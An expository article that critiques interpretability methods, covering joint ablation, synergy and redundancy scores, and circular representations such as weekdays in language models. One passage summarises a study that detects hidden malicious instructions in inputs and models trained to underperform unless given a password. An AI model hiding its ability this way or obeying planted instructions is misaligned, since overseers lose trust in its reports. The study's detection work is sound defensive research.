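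*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the ambiguity about the parallel circuits disappears if an explanation must also predict the effect of intervening on each component separately. An explanation that includes only the first circuit wrongly predicts that ablating it will stop the behaviour, while one that includes both correctly predicts that the behaviour will survive. More complicated redundancy may require intervening on several components at once, and there are usually too many combinations to test them all.

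A circuit can be uniquely correct only relative to a set of prompts, a way of ablating components, a list of interventions whose effects it must predict, and a limit on how complex the explanation can be. Researchers can choose these before searching for a circuit, then report every circuit that fits. If a feedforward loop appears in only some of those circuits, the experiments haven't shown that the network depends on it.

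### A transistor for one video game

Even a highly specific effect can suggest the wrong function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor whose design is completely known. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.

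None of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because no part of the chip is dedicated to that game. The transistors carry out small general operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the chip can no longer perform. For example, adding 1 and 2 in binary (01 + 10 = 11) doesn't require carrying a digit, but adding 1 and 1 does (01 + 01 = 10). If a part that handles this carry breaks, a program that only adds 1 and 2 will still work, while one that adds 1 and 1 will fail. The part would pass a test of specificity on these two programs, although its function isn't specific to either of them.

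Jonas and Kording's study doesn't show that lesions are useless, because they tested only three behaviours and recorded little more than whether each game ran. Someone who thought the part was for one program would expect every other program to work without it, while someone who understood its role in carrying could predict which new programs would fail. Testing those predictions would distinguish the two explanations.

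Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their circuit. If the network finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, mentioning Mary again should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The network ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence didn't by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the network handles them.

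## Do groups of units do work that their members do not do alone?

To find out whether the components of a circuit contribute separately or only achieve something together, researchers have to ablate them in different combinations and compare the results. Ablating one component at a time shows only what the network loses without that component, and ablating the whole circuit shows only what it loses without all of them.

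### What joint ablation measures

Take two units, A and B, and let v(T) be the network's performance when only the members in T are intact. So v(A) is the performance with B ablated, and v(∅) is the performance with both ablated. The rest of the network stays as it is. The interaction of the pair is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

This is what the two units add together, minus what each adds when the other is missing. A positive value is synergy and a negative one is redundancy. Two made-up pairs show the difference:

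| Pair | Both intact | Only A | Only B | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| AND | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.50 |

In the backup pair, either unit can perform nearly all of the pair's function alone. Ablating A does 0.02 damage, ablating B does 0.03, and ablating both does 0.50, ten times the sum of the first two. In the AND pair, each unit is useless without the other, so ablating one does as much damage as ablating both.

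The interaction equals the sum of the single damages minus the joint damage, so it is negative when the joint damage exceeds that sum. A negative interaction means the pair is redundant, but it is easy to mistake for synergy because the joint effect is larger than the sum of its parts.

The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose that A and B each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and that the only other answer has a logit of 0. The interaction is zero on the logit scale. If the right answer's logit is −4 with both units ablated, its probability is 0.02 with neither unit, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is +0.28. If the logit starts at 0 instead, each unit still adds 2, but the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28.

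For larger groups, the same idea gives the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who gave the formula in 1963:

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T).

The sum covers every subset T of the group S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of members. For three units,

Δ(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅).

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) equivalently defines a group's dividend as its value minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. A property listed in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) also implies that Δ(ABC) is the interaction of A and B with C intact, minus their interaction with C ablated. Several other measures of interaction are built from these dividends, according to *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023).

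Pairs and trios can give quite different answers:

| Trio | Performance with 3, 2, 1 and 0 units intact | Each pair, with the third unit ablated | Dividend of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed, otherwise a guess | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Any two are enough | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | −2 |

When all three units are needed, a search through the pairs finds nothing. When any two are enough, every pair is synergistic, and the three pairs would add 3 in total. The trio achieves only 1, so its dividend is −2. A negative dividend for three units therefore doesn't show that they fail to cooperate.

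*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) criticises scores that give each pair of inputs a single signed number. It uses the exclusive or of three inputs, a case of the all-needed kind. Some of these scores are zero for every pair and miss the effect. Others average over the cases where the third input is present and absent. In the table's example, that gives (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 for each pair, so one three-way effect looks like three pairwise ones.

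### Two meanings of "synergistic"

Researchers don't all use the same sign for synergy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for the attention heads behind sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. They gave the Gemma-2-9B-it model personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They ablated heads and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. They called a pair of heads synergistic if ablating both changed the predictions by more than the sum of the changes from ablating each alone, and redundant if it changed them by less.

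The table shows four of the six reported pairs, all for the warm persona. The last column gives the result of the formula above, with negative KL divergence as the performance measure.

| Heads | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Ratio | Label in the study | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic | −0.014 |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | Synergistic | −0.004 |
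| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Redundant | +0.012 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Redundant | +0.013 |

The formula would reverse all six labels. This is partly a matter of terminology, but it also affects the explanation. Jain and colleagues think that the pairs they call redundant do little joint damage because the heads compensate for each other. But a head can't compensate for another when both are ablated, so if they were backups, ablating both should do far more damage than ablating either alone. In these pairs, ablating both did less damage than ablating one of them alone. A ratio below 0.5 always means this, because the larger of two damages is at least half their sum. That would fit two heads that push the predictions in opposite directions.

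The KL divergence could also produce such ratios without any interaction, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability, and ablating either of two heads raises the first answer's logit by 0.2. Each ablation gives a divergence of about 0.005. Ablating both raises the logit by 0.4 and gives about 0.020, twice the sum of the separate divergences, so the ratio is 2 even though the effects on the logit add up. If the two ablations change the logit by equal amounts in opposite directions, they cancel and the ratio is 0. All six ratios lie between 0 and 2. Measuring changes in particular logits would show whether the heads interact.

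A single ratio is even harder to interpret for larger groups. The sum of the single damages minus the joint damage equals

Σ (|T| − 1) × Δ(T),

which adds up the dividends of all the subgroups T with two or more members and gives larger ones more weight. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this total. Jain and colleagues found ratios of 0.17 to 0.24 when they ablated six heads at once and 0.96 to 1.48 when they ablated ten. These results don't show which subgroups are responsible. Even the ten heads together accounted for less than 5% of the effect of removing a full layer's output.

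### Ten heads in every combination

Aghilar and colleagues ran a more complete test on the GPT-2 circuit that identifies indirect objects. They picked ten heads that cover its main roles and measured the difference between the two names' logits with each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of these heads intact. Each pair of heads has 256 interactions, one for every combination of the other eight. They recorded each pair's strongest synergy and strongest redundancy across those combinations. The table shows the averages for pairs with the same roles.

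| Pair of roles | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two different detectors of the repeated name (a duplicate-token head and an induction head) | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction head and a head that passes its signal on | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token head and a head that passes its signal on | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two heads that pass the signal on | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

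This agrees well with the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by other means. Two heads that detect the same thing in parallel are redundant, while a detector and the head that passes on its signal are synergistic. One caption in the paper describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but the numbers for the name movers and for the heads that pass the signal on show more synergy than redundancy. The method also records extremes, so these numbers don't show how a pair usually interacts.

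A head's contribution can depend heavily on which other heads are intact. With the other nine heads ablated, restoring one of the name movers lowered the score by 0.05. With the most favourable combination of other heads intact, restoring it raised the score by 0.53.

These results are good evidence that some groups of heads do work that their members can't do alone. But this synergy doesn't imply that a group represents something that no single member does. Any two steps that a calculation needs in sequence have synergy, meaning a positive interaction, because neither is useful without the other.

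### A "synergistic core"

A much broader claim comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They argue that language models develop a core of synergistic components, similar to one that neuroscientists have reported in the human brain, and that it drives the models' performance. They measured synergy from recorded activity instead of joint ablations, in four steps:

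1. They gave each model 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to creative writing, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At every token, they recorded the size of each attention head's output (its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values). This gave 100 numbers per head for each prompt.
3. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much the two current numbers reveal about the next two. A method called integrated information decomposition splits this information into 16 parts. They used the part that is synergistic at both steps and the part that is redundant at both.
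4. They averaged these values over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

An example of lasting synergy is two units that each switch between 0 and 1 at random but either always match or always differ. Neither unit's current value alone helps predict the next step, but the two values together can be used to predict whether the next two will match. An example of lasting redundancy is two units that always have the same slowly changing value.

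A head's final score is its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank, with both ranks counted from the lowest. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70. A head with little synergy can still score highly if it has less redundancy than most other heads.

Heads in the middle layers had higher scores than heads in the early and late layers. This pattern held for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and for DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the team analysed experts (alternative subnetworks, only some of which process each token) instead of heads. To test whether the architecture alone produces the pattern, the team examined saved versions of Pythia-1B from different points in its training. The scores looked random across layers at the start, and the pattern emerged gradually. This is good evidence that training creates the pattern, although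 many other properties of a network also change during training.

The team then tested whether the high-scoring components matter more:

| Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate heads or experts one after another, highest score first | Five random orders | Predictions changed more in all four models |
| Add random noise to the weights of the highest-scoring 25% | Random components; the most redundant ones | Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell most for the high scorers and least for the redundant ones |
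| Train only the highest-scoring half of the heads by reinforcement learning | A random half; the most redundant half | Higher accuracy than either, with Hedges' g of about 1.4 and 5.0 |
| Train the same halves on worked solutions | The same | No significant differences |

The ablation test measured changes in output with the KL divergence and fed the ablated model the original model's response, so that early changes in wording couldn't build up. The training experiments used a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads.

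Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, which here is the variation between training runs. If runs typically differed by 0.4 percentage points, a g of 5.0 would be a gain of only 2 points. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 is just large enough to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and therefore depends on synergy, while training on worked solutions promotes memorisation. But the two kinds of training also used different datasets, so either the training method or the data could explain the results.

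### Synergy or depth?

The biggest problem with these experiments is that the synergy score varies with depth. The highest-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, the most redundant ones are mostly near the two ends, and randomly chosen ones are spread throughout. None of the experiments compared heads from the same layers.

Depth alone could therefore produce the results. Suppose that synergy makes no difference, that half the heads are in the middle layers, and that adding noise to a middle head lowers accuracy by 3 points, while adding it to an early or late head lowers it by 1. Noise in the high-scoring heads would then lower accuracy by about 3 points per head, noise in random heads by about 2, and noise in the redundant heads by about 1, which is the order the team found. The middle layers might also be the best ones to train by reinforcement learning, for reasons unrelated to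 synergy.

A better control would have as many heads in each layer as the synergistic group does. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports such an experiment on a different group of heads. Ablating a "community" of 184 heads in GPT-2-large removed 108.5% of the model's gain from induction, compared with a median of 20.3% for five random groups matched by layer. In Pythia-2.8B, however, the community took up so much of some layers that 222 of the 443 heads in each control had to come from the community itself. The same could happen with a synergistic core that fills most of the middle layers, in which case one could compare the more synergistic half of each layer with the less synergistic half.

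The size of a head's output is also a crude summary of what the head does. If a head writes (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John", the size is 1 in both cases, so the measure cannot distinguish the two names. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The measure also covers only pairs, so the results reflect how common synergy is between two heads, not in larger groups, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Rosas co-wrote both papers. They also propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. The core study doesn't test this directly, because it measures the information heads carry about the later sizes of their own outputs, not about the right answer.

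Even with matched controls, these ablations wouldn't show that the heads work as a group. If 100 heads each add 0.3 points of accuracy independently, ablating all of them lowers accuracy by 30 points even though the heads don't interact. Testing for interactions would require comparing the damage from ablating all the heads with the damage from ablating smaller subsets. The study provides reasonable evidence that its score identifies important parts of a model, but much weaker evidence that they are important because they are synergistic.

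### Negative interactions among three heads

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Every measured group of three heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama had a negative dividend, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

This "value" isn't performance either. For each of 500 mathematics problems, Bouchaffra labelled each head by the positions it attended to most. The value of a group depends on the entropy H of its labels, which measures how varied they are. The interaction of a pair is H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), which can't be negative, and the interaction of a trio is

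H(AB) + H(AC) + H(BC) − H(A) − H(B) − H(C) − H(ABC).

With only 500 examples, an estimated entropy can't exceed ln 500, about 6.215, and it reaches that ceiling when every example has a different label. The pair values for BERT are almost all 6.215, so nearly every example must have had its own label. When all the entropies are at the ceiling, the interaction of a trio is 3 × 6.215 − 3 × 6.215 − 6.215 = −6.215. Three independent heads that picked labels at random from a huge set would give the same result. If one head has a lower entropy and everything else is at the ceiling, the interaction is minus that head's entropy. This seems to explain the GPT-2 example of −5.403, since the lowest pair value in that layer is about 5.4. The negative values could therefore easily come from having too few examples.

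Bouchaffra also removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest importance scores. This raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when the heads were chosen at random. But the scores used only single heads and pairs, so the result doesn't support the claim about trios.

Even if the negative values were reliable, they wouldn't contradict the synergistic core. The measurements for BERT and GPT-2 come from the first layer, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also expect redundancy. One study measures where heads attend, and the other measures how the size of their output changes over time. The example in which any two units are enough also shows that a trio can have a negative dividend even when all its pairs are synergistic. Testing whether the studies conflict would require the same heads, the same measure of performance, and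 joint ablations of both pairs and trios.

### Too many combinations

Testing one group of k units takes 2^k combinations, so a trio needs eight and a group of ten needs 1,024. Searching for groups is much harder. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible combinations of intact heads. The number of parts in an information decomposition grows even faster, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three, 7,579 with five and nearly 8 million with six. Riedl and Rosas therefore suggest calculating only the parts of interest, analysing small subsets such as trios, or using a summary of the net balance of synergy and redundancy.

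Noise is another problem. A dividend for k units combines 2^k measurements. If their errors are independent and equally large, the error in the dividend is 2^(k/2) times the error in one measurement, which is 2 times for a pair and 32 times for a group of ten.

Sampling can reduce both problems. Aghilar and colleagues measure all four terms of a pair's interaction with the same random replacement values. This cancels much of the noise, but only if the errors in closely related combinations tend to rise and fall together. When there are too many combinations to try, they test a sample. For chest X-rays divided into 196 patches, they used 1,000 sampling steps instead of trying about 10⁵⁹ combinations. A sample can miss the combination in which a unit matters least, so a unit may seem to contribute in every combination when it does not.

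Guarantees can still require many samples. Suppose performance lies between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to be 95% sure that the averages for all 1,024 combinations of ten units are within 0.05 of their true values. By the paper's formula, that takes about 2,100 samples per combination, or over 2 million in total. A pair's interaction, which combines four averages, could still be wrong by up to 0.2.

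Another approach is to assume that only a few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a method that ablates many sets of heads, measures the network's accuracy each time, and fits a model with few interactions to the results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The method also chose better heads to keep than the two baselines did. But the measure of how much interactions matter ignores their sign, so it doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

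Sampling works worst when a large group does something that no smaller part of it can do. If a behaviour needs all ten heads in a group and each head is intact half the time, only one sample in 1,024 will show it. A researcher who already has a particular group in mind can avoid most of this sampling. For a feedforward loop, testing how the three units interact takes eight combinations of intact and ablated units, and testing how the three connections interact takes another eight.

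## When has a loop been shown to carry information?

The tests in the last few sections remove or replace units, heads and connections. A loop in a network's activity allows a more direct test. An experimenter can match each position on the loop to a value of some variable, move the network's state to another position, and check whether the network behaves as though the variable had changed. A convincing demonstration has four parts:

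- *A variable with the same shape as the loop.* The days of the week repeat, so they fit on a circle. People's ages don't.
- *An intervention along the loop*, which changes the position and as little else as possible.
- *A predicted change in behaviour* that depends on how far the state moves.
- *A control off the loop*, meaning a change of similar size in another direction, which should not have the same effect.

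The best-studied loops in language models come close to meeting all four conditions. But they also show that a loop can carry information without the network using its circular shape.

### Moving a state around the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for circles in the activations of language models. Each feature an autoencoder learns has a direction in activation space. The team grouped features with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result. In GPT-2, the plots for three groups showed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months, and one with the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

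The team then asked three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing a day or month at random | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a circle's presence says little about what a model can do with it.

To test whether the other two models use the circle, Engels and colleagues numbered the days d from 0 to 6 and gave each the position

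(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

which puts neighbouring days about 51° apart. They fitted a linear map from the activity at the day's token to these positions. They then moved the state to a different day's position and set the rest of that layer's activity at the token to its average. For example, moving the state by 154° takes it from Monday to Thursday, so the answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

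In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's entire activity at that token. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's, which corresponds to being about 13 times as likely. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. The patch probably didn't work by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use, a risk described in an earlier section, because replacing the whole layer's activity changed the answers too.

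The team also moved the state to positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the state's angle and much less on its distance from the centre.

These experiments are good evidence that the plane containing the circle encodes the day of the week, but weaker evidence that the circular arrangement matters. A model could use the positions as seven separate labels, and moving the state from one position to another would still change the answer.

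### Adding on other circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does not add days or months by rotating its state around the circle. If it did, it could add two days with a rotation of 103°. The circle for the starting day or month is present at that word's token. At layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, the model combines the starting day or month with the number to be added, but no reliable circle for the answer appears at that token until layers 22 to 25.

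The model instead adds ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. To show this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activity from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from months to addition, it tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114). The copied activity also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15. Both mean March and share a position on a circle of 12 months, so the circle of months can't be what carries the sum.

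The sum does lie on circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 7 or 12. On a circle with period T, the number n has the position

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The numbers 14 and 24 are both at 144° when T is 10, but they are on opposite sides of the circle when T is 20, at 252° and 72°. Several circles together can therefore distinguish numbers that share a position on one circle.

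Feucht and colleagues found these circles using only addition problems, then moved the state around the same circles in questions about days, months and hours. The answers shifted towards the predicted ones. This is strong evidence that the tasks share a mechanism, although the team had to place the state ten times as far from the centre as usual to get the effect.

They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to these circles. Ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

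These results are consistent with those of Engels and colleagues, because the circle of months can carry the starting month into a calculation done elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues didn't determine how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied only one model, so the circle may play a larger role at that later step or in other models.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Finding a loop with persistent homology doesn't establish that the variable is continuous. Suppose seven points are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. If we join points whose distance from each other is within some threshold, a loop appears at a threshold of 0.87 and doesn't fill in until 1.95. The loop is long-lived even though it has only seven points.

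There is some evidence that language models use the space between the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its position slightly towards the previous or next day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the model's state along it in small steps. Between Monday and Thursday, the most likely answer passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved the state in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes went to unrelated words.

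The straight line is a useful control because it has the same endpoints, but it also leaves the region the model normally uses. On a perfect circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where no day is clearly represented. The comparison shows that staying near the curve matters, but it does not distinguish a model with seven states from one with a continuous range of them.

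Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue for seven states. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state around the curve at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and rapidly in between. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was smallest along seven spokes, one through each day, that extended inwards and outwards from the ring.

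Low sensitivity is only indirect evidence of a distinct state, and Gupta and colleagues found that the logits of weekday names account for much of the pattern. Their time-of-day test is more convincing. They changed the activity at the day's token in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the space between days represents time, moving that activity halfway to the next day's should change the predicted hour.

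| Change to the day's token | Effect on the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Halfway to a neighbouring day, along the ring | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Same size, in a random direction off the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |
| Same size, off the ring in the direction that separates early from late | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

This experiment has all the parts of a good test, including controls of matched size, and its result is negative. The model represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues observed are real, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

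Uncertainty between two days didn't put the state between them on the ring either. As prompts became more evenly balanced, the state moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. Ordinary text gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts ending in a day's name and made seven versions of each, one per day. The surrounding text mostly shifted the states for all seven days together, and after subtracting this shared shift they found seven separate clusters.

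So the ring encodes which day it is, but positions between days probably mean nothing. This may be because weekdays are discrete, and a circle of colours might give a different result.

### Counting characters along a curve

A study from Anthropic gives better evidence that a model uses a representation's shape, although the shape is an open curve and not a loop. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

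The team calculated the average residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. The curve has two ends, like the range of counts, because 150 isn't close to 1.

Ablating these directions substantially increased the model's prediction error only when the next token was a line break. The control, ablating the same number of random directions, is fairly weak because random directions usually contain much less of the activity, so removing them changes less. It is more persuasive that the effect was specific to line breaks.

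Gurnee and colleagues' second intervention moved the state along the curve. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters out of a maximum of 50, and the next word, "aluminum.", needs ten with its space. The word doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. If the count were 38, it would fit. The team replaced the average activity for the true count with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break. Replacing only the part in the six directions was enough to change the prediction.

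They also explain why the model needs a curve. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. As a simplified example, suppose that a count of i characters lies at an angle iφ on a circle and a line width of k lies at kφ. If the head first rotates the count by εφ, its score is

cos((k − i − ε)φ).

The score is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If φ is 2° and ε is 5, the score is 1 with five characters left and 0.5 with 35 left. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product does not peak at a particular difference.

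Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights perform this kind of rotation on the real curve. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number of characters remaining. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted that there had to be others. The calculation depends on how the positions are arranged, which has not been shown for the weekday ring.

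A detail of the shape need not have its own function. The curve has ripples, and the team produced similar ripples in a simulation that packed 100 points into six dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. They argue that rippling is an efficient way to keep many values distinct in few dimensions.

Knowing the mechanism also helped the team disrupt it. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminium drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs the team tried had only a moderate effect, and the effect correlated with how much attention a pair drew away. This supports their account of the heads, but it doesn't test the curve separately.

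T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, also found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line. Model size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks.

### Topological differences without a variable

Other studies use persistent homology to compare whole clouds of activity, without matching positions to a variable. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of six language models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on normal inputs and on inputs containing hidden malicious instructions. They also studied models that had been trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The adversarial inputs produced more spread-out activity with fewer loops, which formed at larger distances.

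For each layer they examined, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 normal activations and 64 samples of 4,096 adversarial ones. They summarised the topology of each sample with up to 41 statistics and trained a simple classifier on them. In Mistral 7B, the classifier was right every time. Linear methods applied to the raw activations were 87% to 99.5% accurate at the first layer and at least 99.5% accurate at the later layers tested.

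These figures aren't directly comparable because the topological method classifies a sample of thousands of inputs, while the linear methods classify one input at a time. Suppose a measurement differs on average between the two kinds of input by a tenth of its standard deviation. The best cut-off would classify about 52% of single inputs correctly. But averaging over 4,096 independent inputs makes the random variation 64 times smaller, so the best cut-off would then classify 99.9% of samples correctly. The classifier's training and test samples also shared many activations, because the dataset has only a little over 62,000 examples.

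The most informative statistic was the average distance at which separate points join into one piece. Like neural persistence, it is computed from a spanning tree, and it mostly measures how spread out the points are. The number of loops was also informative, but the two kinds of statistic were strongly correlated. Fay and colleagues have good evidence that adversarial inputs change the distribution of activity in a similar way across models, which could be useful for monitoring large batches of inputs. Their comparisons don't show that the models use the loops, or that restoring the normal number of loops would stop an attack.

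*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) followed four models through fine-tuning on helpful, harmless or mixed data. Most of the topological change came very early, and the different kinds of data led to distinguishable paths. This helps show when the activity reorganises. Checking whether topology changes at a different time from simpler properties, such as the average distance between points, could show whether it adds anything. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) similarly reports topological patterns associated with how well a network separates classes and how robust it is.

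All three studies, like the work on cavities in the Blue Brain simulation, reach the third rung of the ladder at most. A count of loops doesn't specify what a position on any of them means, so an experimenter can't use it to decide what to manipulate or to predict a particular change in behaviour.

### A compass in the fly's brain

The fruit fly's brain has a loop with a much clearer meaning. The fly's compass neurons connect within the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped region at the centre of the brain. At any moment, their activity is concentrated in one part of the ring. According to *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and it tracks the fly's heading even in darkness. Heading is a circular variable, since a 360° turn returns the fly to its original direction, so heading and the ring have the same shape.

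The leading explanation is a ring attractor, a network whose activity settles into a single bump that can rest at any angle. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* describes the evidence that the fly's circuit has the connections and dynamics of such a network. The bump also persists when the fly stops moving.

A bump alone is weak evidence, so it matters whether the bump persists. As *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) explains, a visual cue could create a bump simply by exciting the neurons at one place on the ring. To keep the bump after the cue disappears, the model also needs connections through which nearby neurons excite one another, which sustains the activity, and inhibition across the whole ring, which stops it from spreading. A separate set of connections can then shift the bump when the fly turns. *Angular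 velocity integration* describes such a circuit, in which another population of neurons carries the speed of the turn and moves the bump around the ring.

Experimenters can also move the bump by changing what the fly sees. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists several responses that a ring attractor should show and that researchers have observed in the fly. If the cue moves, the bump slides or jumps to follow it. With two competing cues, the bump settles on one and only occasionally switches to the other, whereas neurons that simply responded to cues would be expected to produce two bumps.

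Changing the scene also affects the rest of the fly's visual system, so the closest equivalent to moving a state around the weekday circle is to stimulate the compass neurons directly. In a ring attractor, strong enough stimulation at one point should create a new bump and suppress the old one, and the new bump should remain after the stimulation ends. If the fly steers by the bump, it should also turn by a predictable angle. Spreading the same total stimulation evenly around the ring would be a good control, because it favours no direction.

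### Loops in activity and loops in wiring

A circular variable can be represented without a physical ring of neurons like the fly's. According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, the equivalent neurons in locusts and bees lie along an arc, and the cells that track heading in mammals are spread over several brain regions. The activity of the mammalian cells still appears to move around a ring, although nobody has been able to measure how the cells connect to one another. A language model represents the weekdays as a circle even though its signals only travel forward through the layers.

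The activity of grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their location, has a more complicated shape, but that shape reveals little about wiring or use. Each cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular triangular pattern. In a group of cells with the same spacing and orientation, the group's activity pattern repeats when the animal moves one full spacing along either of two directions. The possible patterns therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with β0 = 1, β1 = 2 and β2 = 1.

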